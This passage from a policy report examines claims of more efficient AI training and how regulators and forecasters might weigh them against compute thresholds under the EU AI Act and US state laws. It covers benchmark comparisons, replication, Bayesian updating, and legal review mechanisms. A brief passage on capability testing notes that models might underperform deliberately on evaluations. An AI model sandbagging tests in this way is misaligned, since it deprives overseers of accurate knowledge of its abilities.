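| Same, with each word of the question visible to all the others | 1 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM-Text | 1 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 96 | 59.6 | 38.4 | 24.2 |
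| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 162 | 58.0 | 77.7 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B (Alibaba) | 432 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 34.2 |

On MATH, even the Transformer with ordinary training beat two models that had used 96 and 432 times as much compute. That Transformer had neither the new design nor the new training objective, so the likely cause is the data. The developers trained only on questions with answers, many of them mathematical, while the other models learned mostly from general text. The two-module design scored 7 to 9 points higher on these tests than the best Transformer, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the headline claim.

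The published scores are not enough to convert those points into a compute-equivalent gain, because the Transformer was trained with only one amount of compute. Training it with two, four and eight times as much would show where it catches up, and would cost about $25,000.

The disclosure form would also include the following details. The $1,500 figure excludes the paper's comparison runs, which took about 12 times as much compute as the headline run, and the larger models that wrote some of the answers in the training data. The developers tested their design only at 0.6 and 1 billion parameters and leave larger models to future work. They describe performance as "competitive" without stating a margin.

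The remaining doubt is about performance on unseen tasks. Wang and colleagues searched the training data for long word sequences copied from the test questions. They found a statistically significant effect on one reading test, DROP, but the model still scored 81.1 on clean questions, against 82.3 overall. Such a search finds only copied text. FLAN, one of the largest sources of the training data, converts academic datasets into instructions, including the practice questions for DROP and several of the other tests. Training on practice questions is legitimate, but it can raise a benchmark score without an equal rise in general ability. A hidden test, like the one HRM took, would show how large this effect is.

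### Who could run the checks

ARC Prize formalised its checks in November 2025, when it announced a verification programme in which an independent academic panel audits the testing process. Five AI companies sponsor the organisation's newest benchmark, a possible conflict of interest that adds to the need for such an audit. For the older puzzles, developers of special-purpose systems have had to publish their code and keep a test run below $10,000 and 12 hours. ARC Prize also keeps its own measurements separate from those of others, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* carries a warning that most of the scores are self-reported and unverified.

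MLCommons is the obvious place to run reruns and matched baselines because it already has rules, reference code and competitors willing to review each other's logs. To build a scaling ladder, it would need a language-model task that is run at several scales.

Government institutes have more access. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test leading models, sometimes before release, and employ people who could run a replication. But they concentrate on dangerous abilities and security. Testing each claim with a series of increasingly large training runs, up to 10^24 FLOP, would also cost several million dollars. Sharing the work between countries would make sense because every regulator needs to know whether the claim holds.

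The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has the clearest legal route to closed developers' records. The AI Act requires providers to document the number of operations and the time used in training, and the Office can request those documents. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. No American state law gives a regulator equivalent powers over training records, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest companies to have yearly outside audits. An auditor hired to examine safety controls could also compare the training logs with the stated operation count, if the contract allows it. Because the company pays the auditor, a regulator should ask who chose the records the auditor saw.

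### Trade secrets and the spread of methods

Developers have good reason to keep training records private, because a competitor could save months by reading which data, settings and failed experiments led to a model. Most regulatory questions can be answered with far less detail. An inspector who has examined the logs on the company's premises can publish the operation count, the baseline, the gain and its confidence interval, while keeping the training recipe confidential. However, nobody else can then check the inspector's work. Having two teams inspect the logs separately, with the analysis fixed in advance, would provide some protection.

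Replicating a new and powerful method also risks spreading it. If a public report confirms a large gain, every developer learns that the method is worth copying, and working code makes copying easy. Even an unfavourable check can help other developers. ARC Prize's ablations showed which part of HRM accounted for its performance, and TRM soon reached a higher score with a simpler design and a quarter of the parameters.

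If a method is already public, as HRM was, withholding the check would protect little and would leave the exaggerated claim in circulation. There is a stronger case for withholding details when a developer has disclosed a gain but not the method behind it. The checker can then give the full report to regulators and publish only the size of the gain and the scale at which it holds, which forecasters need. If the check finds no gain, the checker can publish everything that the developer's trade secrets allow, since sharing a method that doesn't work poses no risk.

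## Which claims regulators and forecasters should discount

Few efficiency claims will go through a full set of checks, and the checks that do take place usually finish long after the headlines. In the meantime, a regulator has to decide whether to look into a claim, and a forecaster has to decide how far to move an estimate. Five questions, none of which needs a new experiment, are enough to sort most claims:

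1. Does the claim concern the training compute of a general-purpose model whose abilities could be dangerous? If the saving is in memory, price or answering speed, the operation count has not changed.
2. Does the developer compare the new method with a matched baseline? Tuning a single setting made AdamW up to twice as fast, so a twofold gain over copied settings may be no gain at all.
3. At what scale did the developer test the method? A run of 10^19 FLOP is a millionth of the European threshold, and a test at one scale gives no clue to whether the gain grows or shrinks.
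4. Has an independent team reproduced the result, with its own settings and on data that the developer did not choose?
5. Does a finished model exist that outsiders can test?

A regulator considering a training-compute threshold need not examine a claim further if it concerns some other resource. A weak baseline, testing at only one scale and the lack of a replication are each reasons to give a claim less weight, though none of them refutes it. When a finished model is available, testers can find out what it can do before anyone has settled how much compute was used to train it.

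The size of a headline gain is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose one method gives a twofold gain at every scale, while a rival gives only a 1.3-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP but improves as C^0.1, where C is the training compute. At 10^25 FLOP, the rival's gain is 1.3 × 10^0.5, or about 4.1-fold. A modest gain that rises steadily across a series of larger and larger training runs therefore deserves more attention than a large gain from a single small run.

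### From heavy discount to prompt action

The table ranks common types of claim, starting with those that deserve the heaviest discount.

| Type of claim | How to treat it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lower price or smaller memory, presented as cheaper training | Leave estimates of training compute alone | Nobody has shown that the operation count fell |
| A tiny model that beats large ones on one kind of puzzle | Make almost no change | The model may do nothing else, as with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model |
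| A faster training method that only its inventors have tested, at one small scale | Read a claimed twofold gain as 1.1- to 1.4-fold | Tuned re-tests of optimizers mostly gave gains in this range |
| A cheap model built on a stronger one | Accept the cost of the added step, but not as the cost of the whole model | The stronger model's compute is already spent |
| A gain over a matched baseline on a scaling ladder, from one team | Accept most of it within the tested range, and arrange a replication | The team may be biased, and the gain may change at larger scale |
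| A gain that independent teams have replicated, steady or growing with scale | Change the forecast and begin a review of the threshold | The main sources of error are gone |
| A model below the threshold whose tested abilities match those of the leading models | Examine it at once | Its danger does not depend on why training was cheap |

One announcement can contain claims from several rows. The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 was a price, and a forecaster was right to discount it. But the same report described a strong general-purpose model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. That claim mattered to regulators, and a regulator who dismissed the whole announcement as hype would have missed it.

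The range of 1.1 to 1.4 comes from tests of optimizers, mostly in small models. It is a poor guide to claims about better training text, which produced a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 in Patel and Han's experiment. Forecasters need a separate record for each kind of claim that lists the announced gain beside the re-tested one.

### A forecaster's update, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster hears that a new training method needs only a quarter of the usual compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Gains multiply, so the forecaster uses their natural logarithms, which make halving and doubling steps of equal size.

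The forecaster starts from a prior, a belief about methods of this kind before hearing the claim. The prior is a bell curve centred on a gain of 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, so about two-thirds of such methods would have true gains between 0.87 and 1.94. The announcement gets a standard deviation of 0.7 because nobody has tested it, which means that the true gain could easily be half or double the claimed one. Each piece of evidence then counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

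new estimate = (w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂) / (w₁ + w₂), where w = 1/σ²

Here m₁ is ln 1.3, or 0.262, with a weight of 6.25, and m₂ is ln 4, or 1.386, with a weight of 2.04. Their weighted average is 0.539, or a gain of about 1.7×. Later, an independent team with a matched baseline measures a gain of 3×, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the forecaster repeats the calculation.

| Evidence | Gain it points to | Standard deviation (log scale) | Estimate afterwards | 95 per cent interval |
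|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6–2.8 |
| Untested announcement | 4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.9–3.4 |
| Independent replication | 3 | 0.15 | 2.75 | 2.1–3.6 |

The announcement gets only a quarter of the weight when it first appears, and the replication almost replaces it. A forecaster who saw only the replication would estimate 2.7.

If efficiency normally triples each year and the gain comes on top of that trend, taking the announcement at face value would bring a forecast forward by 15 months. The discounted estimate brings it forward by about six months, and the replication raises that to 11 months.

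The calculation treats an announced gain as equally likely to be too high or too low, but developers tend to publish their best results. If announced gains of this kind are typically double the true gain, the forecaster should enter the claim as 2 instead of 4, which lowers the estimate after the announcement from 1.7 to about 1.4. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so a second replication adds less than the formula implies if it uses the same code or the same mistaken baseline as the first.

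### Room for a rare large gain

A prior centred on a 1.3-fold gain is compatible with fast progress across the field. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If gains multiplied fully, 25 gains of 1.3-fold would produce that reduction.

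The bell curve does understate the chance of extreme gains, because its tails are very thin. This prior gives a gain of sevenfold or more a chance of about 1 in 80,000. Yet one invention within a decade, the Transformer, improved on older designs by at least about sevenfold, according to estimates. A forecaster who used this prior in 2017 would have dismissed good evidence for the most important advance of the period.

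One remedy is to mix two bell curves. Suppose, again for illustration, that 95 per cent of new methods come from the prior above and 5 per cent are breakthroughs with gains centred on 5 and a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Question | Single bell curve | With 5 per cent breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate after an untested claim of 4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Chance that the true gain is above 5 | 0.1% | 4% |
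| Best estimate after a replication at 3 | 2.75 | 2.8 |
| Best estimate after a claim of 10 and a replication at 8 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

For an ordinary claim, the heavier tail hardly changes the best estimate, but it makes a very large gain about 40 times as likely. It also lets the forecaster accept strong evidence. With the single bell curve, a forecaster would still lower a careful measurement of 8 to an estimate of 6.5. With the mixture, a replicated gain of that size is almost certainly a breakthrough, so the estimate stays close to the replicated figure.

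The share of breakthroughs is the least certain number in the calculation because there are only a few past examples to estimate it from. It may also be rising. Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. In their model, progress keeps accelerating on its own if a one-unit rise on an index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the increase at 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, with signs of a recent rise. They also list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns. Companies that find the largest gains have little reason to announce them, so a prior based on published methods could miss them.

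### The cost of each mistake

A regulator can overreact to a false claim or fail to react to a true one. If an inflated claim led to a tenfold cut in the European threshold, the rules would apply to training runs costing about $1.8 million in rented chips, down from $18 million now. Many start-ups could afford such a run and would take on duties meant for the largest developers. The number of models covered also grows quickly as the threshold falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017.

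The regulator would also have to supervise every model the lowered threshold covers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European unit that evaluates models has 36 people, and each harmless model they supervise leaves them less time for dangerous ones. If the efficiency claim then proves wrong and the regulator restores the old threshold, developers will have good reason to doubt the next change.

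Dismissing a real advance leaves capable models unexamined and their developers free of the duties that apply above the compute threshold. A regulator can withdraw an unnecessary duty, but this mistake can be permanent if a developer publishes the model's weights and thousands of people download them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, and that nobody has a reliable way to verify the deletion of every copy.

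A simple rule relates these costs to the forecaster's probabilities. Let F be the cost of acting on a false claim, M the harm that action would prevent if the claim is true, and p the probability that it is true. Acting is better on average if

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that missing a gain above fivefold does 100 units of harm, needlessly changing the threshold does 40, and needlessly testing one model does 1. The regulator should then change the threshold only if the probability of such a gain exceeds 29 per cent, but should test the model if it exceeds 1 per cent. After the untested claim in the example above, the mixed prior gives a probability of 4 per cent, which justifies a test but not a change to the threshold. The single bell curve has nearly the same best estimate but gives a probability of 0.1 per cent, which justifies neither.

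### Testing the model before verifying the claim

Early action is therefore easiest to defend when it takes few resources and can be reversed, and when waiting could cause serious harm that can't be undone. The clearest case is a finished general-purpose model that is said to match the leading models with a tenth of the compute, and whose developer is about to release the weights. Checking the efficiency claim with a scaling ladder could take months. But testers could start measuring that same week whether the model helps with cyberattacks or weapons design, and the results would be useful whatever the true compute saving.

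Such tests also have weaknesses. Heim and Koessler point out that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and that testers can rarely prove that an ability is absent. A developer could also train a model to do badly on known tests, and some models might underperform deliberately. A test that finds a worrying ability should therefore count for more than one that doesn't. Heim and Koessler also want testers to fine-tune the model and use other enhancements to measure what a skilled user could get it to do.

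Testing a model directly does not show how much compute someone else would need to build a similar one. Forecasters still need a replication for that, which can continue while the tests are under way. A single dangerous model below the threshold also does not show that the threshold is in the wrong place, because the developer may have relied on a rare dataset or on the outputs of a much larger model. In that case, the regulator should deal with the dangerous model and leave the general rule alone until the replication is complete.

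If an inventor describes a large gain in a paper but has trained only small models, there is no finished model to test, so the sensible first step is to pay for a matched comparison. Lowering a compute threshold at that stage would burden developers who may never use the method.

### What European law allows

European law has separate instruments for a single model and for the threshold itself. For a single model, the Commission can start with the training records that providers must keep. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP, so providers must keep these records even for models at a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, but outsiders can test those themselves.

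Stan reports that since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before their release. Under the European Union's *Article 90* (2024), a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then use its powers to request information and investigate. In a recital to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, the European Commission explains that an alert should need at least a simple majority of the members.

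The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, even if its training compute is below the threshold. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy. Heim and Koessler note that the annex also covers tested capabilities and the number of users. Good test results would be a strong basis for designation, unlike an efficiency claim on its own.

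A designation takes longer to undo than a test. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* lets a provider request reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and only with new and detailed reasons. The article also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has met or will meet the threshold. The provider can include arguments that the model poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end. This exemption makes a somewhat low threshold less burdensome than it looks, though the provider has to prove its case and the Commission has to find staff to judge it.

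The European Commission must adopt a delegated act to change the general rule. *Article 51* also lets it use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could supplement the operation count without replacing it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A delegated act is therefore better suited to a replicated gain or a steady trend than to a newly announced gain.

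Heim and Koessler object that the article lists better hardware alongside better algorithms as a reason to amend the threshold. A cheaper or faster chip lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP but doesn't change what that model can do. That may be a reason to raise the threshold, to spare small firms. A better algorithm makes a model trained with the same compute more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A regulator who treated both kinds of efficiency claim alike could move the threshold in the wrong direction.

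So far, most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads an international report on AI safety, supported a revision.

Any revision will depend on how well the Commission can check the numbers that companies give it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

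### Review clauses in the United States

The states have fewer policy tools. California's yearly review is the obvious place to submit evidence about efficiency. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition of a frontier model, but the Legislature has to enact it. If California alone changed its definition, developers would also lose the near-uniform definition they now face in the three states. Under that definition, the laws don't cover a model below the threshold, however well it does in tests.

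A fixed date for review is worth having. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey of American federal agencies, which were more likely to review a rule if the law set a clear interval for reviews. All the agencies reported that such reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, and more often when the science behind the rule was changing. The article also describes how Congress could speed up rulemaking for a future federal threshold, by letting an agency issue a new rule first and collect public comments afterwards.

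### What a threshold is supposed to track

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall after an efficiency gain depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, a method that all the leading developers adopt doesn't change their ranking, and the threshold may have to rise as they use more compute.

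The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler interpret as a group that changes over time. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using the compute threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, arguing that tracking a fixed level of capability becomes harder as algorithms improve. A legislator could make the threshold adjust automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model.

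A threshold that rises with the leading models can remain useful despite rapid progress, as long as the best models still tend to use the most compute. But it stops covering older capabilities even if no one has made them safe. If a model that can help with a serious cyberattack takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year and 10^25 next year, the rising threshold will soon miss it. Heim and Koessler argue that society may learn to defend itself in the meantime, so the rate of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. That is a reasonable hope for some risks, but a regulator would need evidence of better defences before relying on it.

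The evidence is too weak to adjust compute thresholds for efficiency the way economists adjust prices for inflation, for example by setting a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains include 1.57-fold, 2.7-fold and tenfold. After three years, these would lower the threshold to 2.6 × 10^24, 5 × 10^23 and 10^22 FLOP respectively. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using an efficiency-adjusted measure, partly because there is no agreed way to calculate it.

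### Whether compute thresholds can last

Heim and Koessler's argument for compute as a first filter relies on efficiency improving gradually enough for regulators to keep up. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year and regulators review the threshold annually, it is never off by much more than a factor of three, which a rough filter can tolerate. At 16-fold a year, the rate estimated for catching up with existing models, an annual review is too infrequent. Heim and Koessler advised considering an update to the former American threshold at least every couple of months.

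Their argument has held up less well for training after the main run. In 2024 they recommended leaving it out of the count, because it usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and seemed unlikely to let a model skip several generations. A few months later, DeepSeek's cheap conversion of V3 into R1 showed how much such training can add. In a 2025 study, Heim, now writing with Erben and Negele, concedes that the relation between the compute of the main run and capability has weakened. The three add that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

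In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who also led the 2019 research on what pruned networks forget, doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Cohere, which develops language models, cites Hooker and makes a similar case in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds*. It distinguishes compute from capability and capability from risk, and questions FLOP as a unit of measurement.

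Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds requires only that compute and capability be loosely related, not that any spectacular efficiency claim be true. The large gains from better training text are good evidence that the relation is loose. Hooker's prediction that thresholds will quickly become obsolete is less secure, because the leading developers have kept using more compute as well as better methods. Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude proxy, so they differ from Hooker mainly on whether a crude filter is still useful.

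Others would rather regulate companies than models, with duties that depend on a company's revenue or spending and cover everything it builds. Erben and colleagues do not propose this, but they attribute several of the difficulties they met, such as deciding when an updated model counts as new, to a "model-focused" approach. The evidence on costs supports the idea, since final training runs take only a small share of a developer's research computing and a company-wide rule avoids having to divide the rest between models.

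But a company-based rule is weakest if the efficiency claims are true. If catching up becomes 10 or 20 times cheaper each year, a start-up with no revenue could soon train a model as capable as last year's best. It would escape the heaviest duties in the three American states, which apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and the revenue limit. A regulator who takes this possibility seriously would want those duties to apply to developers that exceed either one, while a regulator who expects slow progress can safely concentrate on the largest companies.

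Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most pessimistic argument, that compute-based governance will probably become infeasible at some point if algorithms keep improving. This could happen, for example, when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett has in mind an international agreement, much stricter than today's laws, that bans training above a certain amount of compute and monitors large groups of chips.

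How soon that point might come depends almost entirely on how fast the compute requirement falls each year. Suppose that training such a model would take 10^26 FLOP today, and that a graphics card performs 10^14 useful operations per second. Running continuously for a year, the card would complete about 3 × 10^21 operations, so the requirement would have to fall about 32,000-fold for one card to train the model in that time.

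| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until one card can do it in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 23 years |
| 3-fold | 9 years |
| 10-fold | 4½ years |
| 60-fold | 2½ years |

Barnett cites rates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The 60-fold figure is fragile, and it describes how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Under a ban, nobody would have trained the dangerous model, so followers would have no outputs to copy and no proof that it could be built. Forethought's estimates also suggest that many gains are much smaller when compute stays low. Both points make the longer times in the table more plausible.

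But a ban could fail long before one card was enough. As the requirement fell, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and developers might learn to train a model across many sites. Barnett also expects no clear warning before the point of no return, so he recommends early measures such as tracking AI chips, keeping their production concentrated and developing ways to monitor how people use them. The case for these measures does not depend on an exact rate of progress, because they would be useful if the compute needed fell threefold a year and more urgent if it fell tenfold.
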